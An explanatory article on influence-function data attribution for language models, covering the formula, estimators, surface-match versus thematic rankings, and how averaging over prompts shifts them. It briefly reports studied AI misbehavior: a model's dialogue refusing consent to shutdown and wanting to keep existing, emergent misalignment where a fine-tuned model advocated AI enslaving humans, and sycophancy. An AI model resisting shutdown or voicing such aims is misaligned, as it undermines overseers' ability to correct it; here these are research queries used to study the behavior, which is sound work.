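# How averaging over prompts changes which training documents rank as most influential

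## What does a training-data influence ranking measure?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training set contributed to something a researcher measures on the trained model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. Each training document shifts the parameters a little. An attribution method starts from the finished model, scores every document and sorts the documents by score. Researchers read the top of the list for clues to why the model produced a false statement, harmful advice or an objection to being shut down.

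The order of that list depends on what the researcher measured. Even with the same model and training data, the documents that rank highest for the answer to one prompt can be quite different from those that rank highest for an average over fifty prompts.

### The counterfactual and the formula

Behind the score lies a counterfactual: how would the model's output differ if one training document had been absent, or had counted for more? Removing the document and training again would settle the matter, but nobody can afford that for every document in a large corpus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a shortcut from robust statistics, the influence function, which replaces removal by a very small change of weight. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss $L$ over $N$ documents, and give one document $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$:

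$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the best parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule carries this movement over to any differentiable number $f$ computed from the model, and the result is the influence score:

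$$I_f(z)=-\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Multiplying the score by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding another copy of the document, and multiplying it by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing it.

The last factor in the formula is the document's loss gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that document rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The gradient tends to be longer for documents that the model predicts badly, so a document can have a large influence just because it is unusual.

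The inverse Hessian converts that push into a displacement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The push moves the parameters only slightly in directions where curvature is high because moving would raise the loss on much of the remaining data, and further in directions where that loss would barely change. The first factor, $\nabla f$, is the query gradient, the direction in which the measured number changes fastest. Its product with the displacement gives the part of the displacement that affects this measurement.

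A model with two parameters shows the effect of curvature. Suppose the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Two documents with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same dot product with the query gradient, but multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives them influences of magnitude 0.1 and 1. Koh and Liang found that this correction mattered in practice for a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, but many came out as harmful once the Hessian was included.

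If $f$ is a loss, a negative score means that extra weight on the document would lower the loss and so make the measured text more likely. Some papers drop the minus sign, and others measure log-probability instead of loss. Under any convention, a researcher looking for the documents that promoted an output ranks first those whose extra weight would make that output more likely.

The derivation assumes that the model has settled at a single best set of parameters, which large neural networks do not do. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which applied the formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, therefore uses a more local counterfactual. It considers how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit a document slightly better, with a penalty for departing from its current outputs and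 parameters. This is a narrower question than how a full training run would have gone without the document, and the paper leaves open how well the answer to one approximates the answer to the other.

### The measurement is the researcher's choice

The researcher has to choose $f$, because the derivation does not fix it. *MAGIC* (2025) defines a measurement function as any map from a trained model to a single number. The most common choice is the loss on one query, which is a prompt paired with an answer. This loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the answer. Another choice is the sum or mean of the losses over a set of queries.

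Smaller decisions, such as which loss to differentiate, also matter. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a one-token answer with the gradient of the negative log-odds of the same answer. The two point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. It therefore shrinks towards zero as the model grows confident in that token.

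Some behaviors have no natural loss, because a judge has to read the model's replies to decide whether they show the behavior. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the open-source attribution library of the same name, describes a method for these cases. The researcher samples several completions to each prompt, has another language model grade them, and weights each completion's gradient by its grade. This again produces one query gradient, and the rest of the formula is unchanged.

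The choice matters most for harmful dispositions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on a narrow set of harmful examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. On questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes recommended illegal acts or asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The rate was higher when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string or in JSON, a data format.

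No single prompt defines a disposition of this kind. The loss on one harmful reply to a question about a difficult boss depends only partly on the inclination to do harm. It also depends on office vocabulary, the habit of answering in numbered steps, spelling and grammar. The same model might answer the same question harmlessly the next time. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that any one sycophantic reply is a poor stand-in for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because there are a great many ways to write one.

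Researchers therefore measure such traits over many prompts. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used 44 questions, on topics ranging from everyday interpersonal advice to the model's worldview, with ten completions per question. They also made the measurement contrastive by giving harmful and harmless completions opposite signs.

### The score on an average is the average of the scores

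With $K$ queries and measurements $f_1,\dots,f_K$, write $\bar f$ for their mean. Differentiation passes through a mean, and the query gradient enters the influence formula only once, as a plain factor:

$$\nabla\bar f=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla f_k$$

$$I_{\bar f}(z)=-\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla f_k\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}I_{f_k}(z)$$

Averaging the query gradients and then scoring each document once gives the same scores as scoring each document on every query and then averaging. Summing instead of averaging multiplies every score by $K$ and doesn't change the ranking. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) defines the influence on a test set as the sum of the influences on its members. This equality doesn't extend to ranks, and a document that ranks first on no single prompt can still rank first on the average score.

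Averaging over the prompts first also takes less compute. The compute-intensive step is multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, which Grosse and colleagues do once per measurement before taking dot products with the documents' gradients. Averaging fifty prompts first requires only one such multiplication, instead of the fifty needed to rank documents separately for each prompt.

### Estimators, and where the equality fails

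The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a large model nobody can even write it down, let alone invert it. Practical methods approximate it or leave it out:

- TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, drops the Hessian and adds up the dot products of document gradient and query gradient at several saved stages of training; the cosine variant divides each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients.
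- EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues brought to large language models, treats each layer of the network separately and builds its curvature matrix from two much smaller ones that a computer can invert.
- TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, rescales and compresses the gradients, corrects them with an approximate Hessian and takes the cosine between document and query.
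- LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed for selecting fine-tuning data, takes the cosine between the update that a training example would cause and the average gradient of a few examples of the target task.

Researchers often compare these methods with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the model or its gradients.

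Quirke and colleagues compared predicted effects with the results of retraining GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on text from Wikipedia. Over 50 queries, the mean rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. It was 0.98 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run and needs much more computation. A ranking from EK-FAC or TrackStar is thus a rough estimate of the counterfactual effects, at least for single queries in that setting.

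Cosines correct for a bias toward short training examples. Xia and colleagues observed that these examples have longer gradients, so a plain dot product heavily favors them and the model trained on the selected data does markedly worse. Dividing by the length of the document's gradient removes that advantage and keeps the score linear in $f$, because it multiplies all of a document's scores by the same constant. But cosines also divide by the length of each query's gradient, so each query counts in inverse proportion to that length, and the average score is no longer the influence on the average loss. The maximum score over queries does not equal that influence either.

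A small example shows the difference. It leaves out the Hessian and counts a positive score as helpful. The two queries have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Document A has gradient (1, 0), document B has (0, 1), and document C has (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between them.

| How the two scores combine | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of dot products | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Mean of cosines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
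| Larger of the two cosines | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Under the plain mean, A ranks first because the query with the long gradient almost entirely determines the ranking. The mean of cosines counts both queries equally, so C, which helps somewhat with each, ranks first. Under the maximum, C ranks last. Long gradients like this one are not unusual, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the completion. A plain mean of losses therefore tends to give more weight to completions the model found unlikely.

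Published methods combine prompts in different ways. TrackStar scales every query gradient to length one, so an average of TrackStar scores is a mean of cosines. LESS averages the raw gradients within each subtask (for example, one language in a multilingual test), takes each training example's cosine with that average, and keeps the example's highest score across subtasks. Neither method's ranking for many prompts is simply the ranking by influence on the mean loss.

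### Surface matches, thematic documents and generic documents

The formula has no term for meaning, and a document can score high without looking relevant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked high-scoring examples by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled data. The examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the grammatical pattern or fact at issue.

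A surface match is a document that scores high because it shares words, names or incidental topics with a query. In one example from Grosse and colleagues, the query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top documents included a passage on Anglican churches in colonial America and a news item about an Israeli coalition government. These documents shared tokens such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were otherwise almost unrelated to it.

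A thematic document is related to the behavior the prompts were meant to show, whatever its wording. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the same query returned a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. Neither shares many words with the dialogue, but both are about wanting to keep living or operating.

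A generic document scores high on almost any query, even one unrelated to the behavior. One cause is gradient size. Chang and colleagues note that training examples with unusually large gradients rank high for many different queries unless the method normalizes them. Another cause is content that nearly every answer draws on. Paulo and colleagues mention the ability to give advice and the ability to write English, which harmful and harmless replies share. Documents that match a format common to the prompts fall between the generic and the thematic. Chang and colleagues still found these after a standard curvature correction, because all their factual queries followed a small number of sentence templates.

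The categories can overlap, since a story about a computer begging to "continue existing" would match the shutdown query in both words and theme. A reader can usually spot a surface match by comparing the document with the prompt. A generic document is harder to recognize, because its high score on the behavior prompts looks like any other high score until someone also scores it on unrelated prompts.

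## Why does a single prompt rank documents that share its words?

A text's gradient depends, at each token, on the preceding text and the correct next token. Two texts with the same words in the same order therefore tend to have similar gradients, and the influence score measures that similarity. How much of a ranking this explains depends on the model, the layers used in the calculation and the kind of question in the prompt.

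### How shared words produce overlapping gradients

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. At each token, a layer multiplies a list of incoming activations, $a$, by its weight matrix. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to compute a second list, the error $\delta$, which is how fast the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient of the weights at that token is the product of the two lists, $\delta a^\top$, an identity that Grosse and colleagues use to build their approximation of the Hessian. The gradient for a whole text is the sum of these products over its tokens.

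Comparing two texts then amounts to comparing every token of one with every token of the other. Without the Hessian, the dot product of their gradients in one layer is

$$\sum_i\sum_j\,(a_i\cdot a'_j)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta'_j)$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens of the query and $j$ over those of the document. In the lowest layers the activations depend mostly on the current token, so the first factor is large where both texts contain the same word. Near the output, the error depends mostly on the token that should come next, so the second factor is large where both texts continue in the same way. A pair of positions needs both. If the activations overlap by 0.9 and the errors by 0.1, the pair adds only 0.09 to the score, against 0.81 if both overlap by 0.9.

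Word order matters for the same reason. Activations reflect the text before a position and errors reflect the text after it, so a document with the query's phrases in reverse order should match poorly. Grosse and colleagues found that training sequences had a significant influence on their models only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and that the influence fell to nearly zero when the order was flipped. BM25 can't make that distinction because it counts words regardless of their order.

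Correcting for curvature does not remove the effect of shared words and may even strengthen it. In the simplest version of the approximation behind EK-FAC, the first factor becomes $a_i^\top A^{-1}a'_j$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the data, and the second factor changes in the same way. The inverse of $A$ shrinks activation patterns that occur in nearly every text more than it shrinks unusual ones, much as BM25 gives more weight to rare words.

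### The word-embedding layer

The connection is easiest to see in a model's first layer, the word embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each word or token. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, applied TracIn to this layer alone. A text uses only the rows for its own words, so its gradient is zero in every other row. The dot product between a training text $x$ and a test text $x'$ reduces to a sum over the words that both contain:

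$$\sum_{w\,\in\,x\cap x'}\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \Theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial \Theta_w}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\Theta_w$ is the row for word $w$. Two texts with no token in common score exactly zero.

A single word can account for most of a score. In one example, a training comment called someone "too lazy to fix tags", and a test comment called its reader too lazy to remember anything. The word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of the total score of −9.2. The score was negative because the two comments had opposite labels, non-toxic and toxic. For a second toxic comment, in which "lazy" described summer days, the total was −3.45. "Lazy" contributed only −0.25 of that, and "end" contributed −3.12.

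The second comment shows that a shared word does not guarantee a high score, even in this layer. A word's gradient reaches the embedding table through all the layers above it, so it depends on the word's context. Yeh and colleagues compared examples that were each a pair of sentences containing "not" once. The similarity for that word was 0.34 between two examples in which it negated a liking for something, and −0.05 when one example used it in "not only".

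To test the rankings, they ranked 50,000 training comments for each of 40 test comments, deleted between 10 and 100 of the most helpful ones, retrained a small toxicity classifier and measured the change in its score for the correct class. The score fell by an average of 0.100 with the embedding-layer ranking and 0.013 with TracIn on the last layer. A ranking that combined keyword similarity with a measure of the loss lowered it by 0.067, two thirds as much as the embedding-layer ranking. The keyword-based method did much worse on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and a single negation can reverse the answer. Deleting the examples it ranked highest lowered the score by only 0.004, compared with 0.198 for a version of the embedding method.

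Yeh and colleagues argue that the embedding layer can detect when documents make the same point in different words. Many language models add a start token and an end token to every input, so any two texts share at least those. The gradients for these tokens also pass through the higher layers and can carry information about meaning. The similarity on the start and end tokens was 1.15 between two sentence pairs with similar content and no words in common, and −0.05 for an unrelated pair.

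The deletion test modestly supports this reply. When the researchers considered only the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap, deleting the top-ranked ones lowered the score by 0.018, about twice the effect of the best last-layer method. The effect disappeared when they left the common tokens out of the calculation. When they trained the embeddings instead of keeping them fixed, no method found low-overlap comments whose removal changed the prediction.

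These models were classifiers, and methods for large language models mostly use other layers. TrackStar skips the embedding layer, and Grosse and colleagues used only the feed-forward layers. The embedding analysis isolates the mechanism but does not measure how much it contributes to a large model's rankings. In another experiment by Yeh and colleagues, on a small news classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. So in later layers, two texts can have similar gradients without sharing many words.

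### A word problem about clips

The best-known example from a large model is a school arithmetic problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Grosse and colleagues paired it with a worked answer of 72. For the 810-million-parameter model, they show an influential passage from a lawsuit over a fallen elevator car, in which the parties dispute whether the clips on a hoist count as safety devices. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study for general readers, describes the passage as semantically unrelated apart from the shared word "clip". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the corresponding passage calculates the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

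Neither passage ranked first in its list. The large model's top document solved a trigonometry problem, which also fits the theme. For the small model, the researchers skipped five sequences that just repeated tokens such as "add", so its top matches were even more superficial than the lawsuit passage. Throughout the study, they set aside sequences in which a handful of tokens carried nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. They leave open whether such sequences reflect an error in the algorithm or a real influence. With these sequences left out, the published examples probably understate how often a few tokens determine a document's rank.

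The lawsuit may still be a correct result for what was measured, which was the log-probability of the whole completion. The completion uses the word "clips" several times, and a text that often uses the word could plausibly make those tokens more likely. The log-probability of any single reply depends on its wording as well as on the arithmetic that interests the researcher.

A second query shows the same contrast across a longer list. The prompt got the model to give false information, and the model answered that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada, with jokes about the band Nickelback and the game ball-in-a-cup. For the smallest model, all of the top 50 sequences contained keywords like these. For the largest model, the top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

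Translating the query is a cleaner test because it removes most of the shared words and keeps the meaning. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, one of them the dialogue about being shut down, and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain that growth, though the evidence is limited to two queries and ten sequences per model.

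The ranking depends on the choice of layers as well as on model size. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers re-ranked the top 10,000 sequences for a role-play query about a superintelligent AI, using one third of the layers at a time. With the upper third, the top sequence was a text on business management that shared the phrase "survive and thrive" with the completion. With the middle third, it was an essay on why a machine with a goal might disable its own off switch. Influence came mostly from the upper layers for queries that called for a memorized quotation or a simple fact, and from the middle layers for mathematics and programming queries.

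### A few extreme scores

The scores behind these lists have a heavy tail, meaning a few documents score far above the rest. Grosse and colleagues scanned more than five million training sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model and found that, for most queries, the 500 highest scores roughly followed a power law. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

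Even so, no single sequence accounts for much of an answer. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the sequence multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries the researchers plotted. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many documents together.

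The top ten documents are therefore extremes from a pool of millions, and one unusually strong match may be enough to put a document on the list. Such matches also had much larger scores in the small model. A passage about Nickelback scored 2.57 for the false answer about Canada, a predicted thirteenfold rise in the answer's probability. The satirical passage shown for the largest model scored 0.096, a predicted rise of about 10%.

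### When the query asks for a fact

For a factual question, shared words are often why a document has influence. One query in the study by Grosse and colleagues was "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index". A model can hardly learn the index's name from a document that doesn't contain it, and the passages shown for the smallest and largest models both mention inflation and the Consumer Price Index. At every model size, the top 100 sequences for simple factual queries often held the information needed for the answer.

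Chang and colleagues studied this at a much larger scale in 2024. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a web corpus of 365 million passages and wrote queries for 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. For each fact, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then the whole web corpus, and checked whether any of the top ten texts stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the top ten texts and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

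| Texts ranked | Method | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Web corpus | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Web corpus | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as those keyword search chose. They also raised it more than the sentences the dataset lists as stating the fact, which raised it by 0.52%. These differences suggest that gradient rankings do more than match keywords. The second test, which measures the change in probability, favors gradient methods because a gradient score predicts the effect of one small training step. This test is also no substitute for retraining the model without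 the text.

For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% did not state it but shared at least part of a name with it. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man, a professor named Alemayehu Mariam, and the portion printed in the paper did not mention the correct answer, Addis Ababa. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of a person may guess from associations between names and nationalities. If so, the shared first name is both a surface match and part of the reason for the model's answer.

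Other passages in the top ten were closer to noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and games. Another query asked which language the word "Présent" belongs to, and the model wrongly answered English. The third-ranked passage for that query was a website notice that kept repeating that an entry was available only in certain languages, including English. The double sum over tokens can raise such a passage's score, because each repetition adds another set of matching pairs. The researchers likewise suspect that repeated tangential statements add up.

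TrackStar retrieved more passages that state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as they were trained on more text. This brought its influence ranking closer to what a person looking for evidence would choose. For facts, this change also favored documents that name the same people and places as the query.

### The overlap in newer models

The experiments so far involved judging a few lists by eye or testing keyword search on a task with known answers. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared the two kinds of ranking directly. They wrote 100 prompts with the help of a language model and had six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters answer each one. For every prompt and answer, they ranked 100,000 documents once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC.

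For OLMo2-1B, a model with openly available training data, the two methods shared 11 of their top 100 documents on average. Most of the documents differed, but the overlap was still about a hundred times the 0.1 expected by chance. It varied widely between prompts, from almost complete agreement to none. Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by subject, so the result does not show which kinds of question produce the overlap.

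The overlap was also uneven. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence, but only 28% of the top 100 by influence were among BM25's top 1,000. A document that shared many of the query's words thus had a fairly good chance of a high influence score, but most of the highly influential documents ranked lower in the keyword search. In one example, about opening locked doors, a document on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by influence.

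With plain gradient dot products instead of EK-FAC, the overlap with keyword search in the top 100 dropped from 11% to 1%. A low overlap can come from noise as easily as from finding deeper themes. In the web-corpus experiment by Chang and colleagues, a plain dot product put a supporting passage in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts, often because it retrieved long, irrelevant texts with large gradients. Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so their lists can include documents that made the answer less likely. They did not retrain any model to check whether the documents on either list had caused the answer.

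Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found much weaker agreement. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each and compared twelve attribution methods on 1,000 random documents for each model and dataset. In one test, they measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing gives 50%. No pairing of a keyword method with a gradient method scored above 65%.

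Keywords don't explain all of that gap. Plain gradient similarity and influence functions, both gradient-based methods, also had a negligible rank correlation across all the documents, although they agreed well on which of two documents mattered more. The two studies also measured agreement on different documents. Anders and colleagues looked at the top of a large, varied pool, where perhaps a few dozen documents are on the query's subject and both methods have a good chance of finding them. A correlation over 1,000 random fine-tuning examples depends mainly on how the methods order documents that have little to do with the query.

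Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbors that four of the methods returned for selected examples. BM25 often matched examples on wording that recurs throughout a dataset, such as standard instructions or a template that assigns the model a persona. Gradient neighbors often had the same structure or kind of reply but few keywords in common. For instance, refusals of unsafe requests appeared beside answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date. These neighbors share a type of answer rather than vocabulary or a theme, and an answer format can come to dominate when many prompts have it in common.

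### Paraphrases, new completions and model size

In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested more directly whether gradient similarity survives a change of wording. They paraphrased 988 fine-tuning examples, both prompt and answer, and used a 1.2-billion-parameter model's gradients to try to identify each original from five candidates. They chose the candidates by BM25 similarity to the paraphrase, which made it harder to succeed on vocabulary alone. Comparing gradients identified the original 99.3% of the time.

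The researchers then kept the paraphrased prompts but let the model write its own answers. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% that guessing would give. A paraphrased answer makes the same points in much the same order, while a newly written one may not. The test also assumes that the original example is the right one to find, but another document could have had more influence on a new answer. Still, the drop suggests that a single-prompt ranking depends heavily on the particular completion, so someone who samples a second answer to the same prompt may get a noticeably different list.

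None of the 2026 comparisons used a model close to 52 billion parameters, so they do not directly test the shift towards abstract documents that Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023. If larger models relied less on shared words, their influence rankings should agree less with BM25. Schoenegger and Roth found that the choice of base model made little difference to agreement between methods, but agreement between keyword and gradient methods was low throughout, so it could not have fallen much further. Anders and colleagues found some agreement in all six of their models and leave larger models as an open question. The evidence that rankings become more thematic as models grow is strongest for reasoning, role-play and translated queries, where Grosse and colleagues compared four model sizes. For a plain factual question, documents that name the answer are still likely to rank highly in a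 larger model.

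## What does averaging over prompts do to the scores?

A ranking for one prompt depends heavily on the wording of one completion. Averaging over many prompts weakens that dependence, because a word that occurs in a single completion affects only one term of the average. But averaging doesn't weaken the effect of features that all the prompts share, including those the researcher didn't mean to measure.

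### Four parts of a query gradient

Take $m$ prompts that a researcher wrote to show one behavior, each with its completion. The gradient for prompt $k$ is the sum of four parts:

$$\nabla f_k=u+v+b+r_k$$

- $u$ is the part shared by all text, such as correct spelling and fluent English.
- $v$ is the part shared by the prompts' format, such as a JSON template or a request for advice with an answer in numbered steps.
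- $b$ is the part shared through the behavior.
- $r_k$ is peculiar to prompt $k$ and reflects its names, topic and phrasing.

We can define these parts using averages. The mean gradient over a broad collection of unrelated queries is $u$. The mean over queries that have the prompts' format but not the behavior is $u+v$, and the mean over all the prompts the researcher could have written for the behavior is $u+v+b$. The remainder $r_k$ is prompt $k$'s gradient minus that last mean, so the remainders average to zero over all such prompts.

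By this definition, $b$ contains everything that distinguishes the behavior prompts from other prompts in the same format, whether or not it is part of the behavior. If every prompt about seeking power mentions a government, political vocabulary becomes part of $b$, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not remove it.

The part shared by all text, $u$, need not be zero for the queries that researchers use. If a model had fully minimized its training loss, the average gradient over the training set would be zero, and so would any part common to all training text. But large models are not trained to that point, and prompts with completions are not a random sample of the training text.

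Averaging over the $m$ prompts gives

$$\nabla\bar f=u+v+b+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}r_k$$

Influence scores are linear in the query gradient, so each document's score splits into the same four parts as the gradient. Averaging over more prompts shrinks only the fourth part.

### Cancellation and dilution

Dilution is the simplest way for the last part to shrink. A document that matches one prompt's details and is unrelated to the others scores $x$ on that prompt and about zero on the rest, so its average over $m$ prompts is about $x/m$.

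A document's scores can cancel when they have opposite signs. A document that scores 6 on one prompt and −6 on another averages zero, even though it matters greatly to both. If a document's scores have random signs and a typical size of 1, their average over $m$ prompts has a typical size of $1/\sqrt m$. With 100 prompts that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a document that scores 1 on one prompt and 0 on the rest.

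Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, found a clear case of cancellation in text classifiers. The dot product between the gradients of two film reviews was almost always positive when the reviews had the same label. When the labels differed, the products clustered sharply around zero, and the larger ones were as likely to be negative as positive. An average over reviews with one label therefore adds up a consistent signal, while reviews with the other label contribute mostly noise.

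To find mislabeled training examples, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the influence scores separately for each label and kept the lowest average. This was more accurate and less variable than one average over all labels, except when they used cosines. Language model prompts do not have such labels, but a similar problem could arise if a prompt set mixed two opposed behaviors, such as reckless advice and excessive caution. Documents that encourage one might discourage the other, which would bring their average scores close to zero.

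Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, call this problem "compensation" and use "dominance" for the case where a few large scores overshadow the rest. In their work on embedding layers, Yeh and colleagues describe a different problem, the "cancellation effect", in which the gradients of training examples pull a parameter in opposite directions, so that training barely changes it.

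A document's average score can be near zero because it had no effect on any prompt or because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Only the separate scores distinguish these cases. Averaging the query gradients first takes less compute but doesn't produce those scores. The *Gradient Collection* page in the documentation for Bergson, an attribution library, describes how to score each query individually or combine the queries into one mean or sum gradient.

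Averaging over prompts also does little about errors that come from the training run. It reduces the effect of each prompt's wording, but every prompt's score uses the same document gradient, so an error in that gradient doesn't cancel. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and compared models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The influence-function scores from two such models had an average correlation of 0.02. Karthikeyan and Søgaard propose averaging each score over several states of the model to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

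### A worked example with three documents

An illustration with invented scores shows how these effects change a ranking. Positive scores mean that a document makes the completion more likely.

Document L shares a rare word with prompt 1. It scores 10 on that prompt and 0 on all the others. Document T is about the behavior. It scores 2 on every behavior prompt and 0 on the control prompts, which resemble the behavior prompts but do not show the behavior. Document G is ordinary, fluent text that scores 3 on every prompt, including the controls.

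| Measurement | L | T | G | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 10 | 2 | 3 | L, G, T |
| Mean of ten prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 | G, T, L |
| Mean of ten prompts minus mean of controls | 1 | 2 | 0 | T, L, G |
| One prompt minus mean of controls | 10 | 2 | 0 | L, T, G |
| Mean of ten prompts, five of which contain L's word | 5 | 2 | 3 | L, G, T |

T and G score 2 and 3 at any number of prompts, while L's average is $10/m$. L falls below G at four prompts, ties with T at five and falls below T at six. Averaging over enough prompts therefore ranks the thematic document above the surface match, but it ranks the generic document above both.

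Subtracting the control scores removes G but not L, because none of the controls contains L's word. A control that repeated the prompt almost word for word would also remove L. Sindlinger and colleagues use such controls when they compare a document's influence on a grammatical sentence with its influence on a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Such close controls are hard to write for open-ended prompts, so ranking T first usually requires both averaging and subtraction.

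The last row shows why a large prompt set can still produce surface matches. If half the prompts contain L's word, L averages 5 and still ranks above T, whether there are ten prompts or a thousand. L's average is 10 times the fraction of prompts that contain the word, so T ranks higher only when that fraction is below one fifth. By the definition above, a word that appears in half of all possible prompts contributes half its effect to the shared parts of the gradient. Averaging over fifty prompts about office life may therefore reduce the effect of office vocabulary less than averaging over ten prompts on ten different subjects.

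*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used a plain average of this kind to study emergent misalignment. The training examples were 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched pieces of secure code. The researchers took models that others had fine-tuned on the insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to coding, and had another language model pick out the clearly misaligned replies. Each training example's score was its mean gradient similarity to these replies. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

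Generic influence mostly doesn't affect this comparison, because both sides contain code of the same kind and format. The Mistral result is good evidence that the averaged gradient contained something specific to the behavior, and the Qwen result is much weaker evidence of this. Neither result shows where insecure code would rank in a mixed corpus, where documents like G could outrank it.

### How much of the averaged gradient the prompts share

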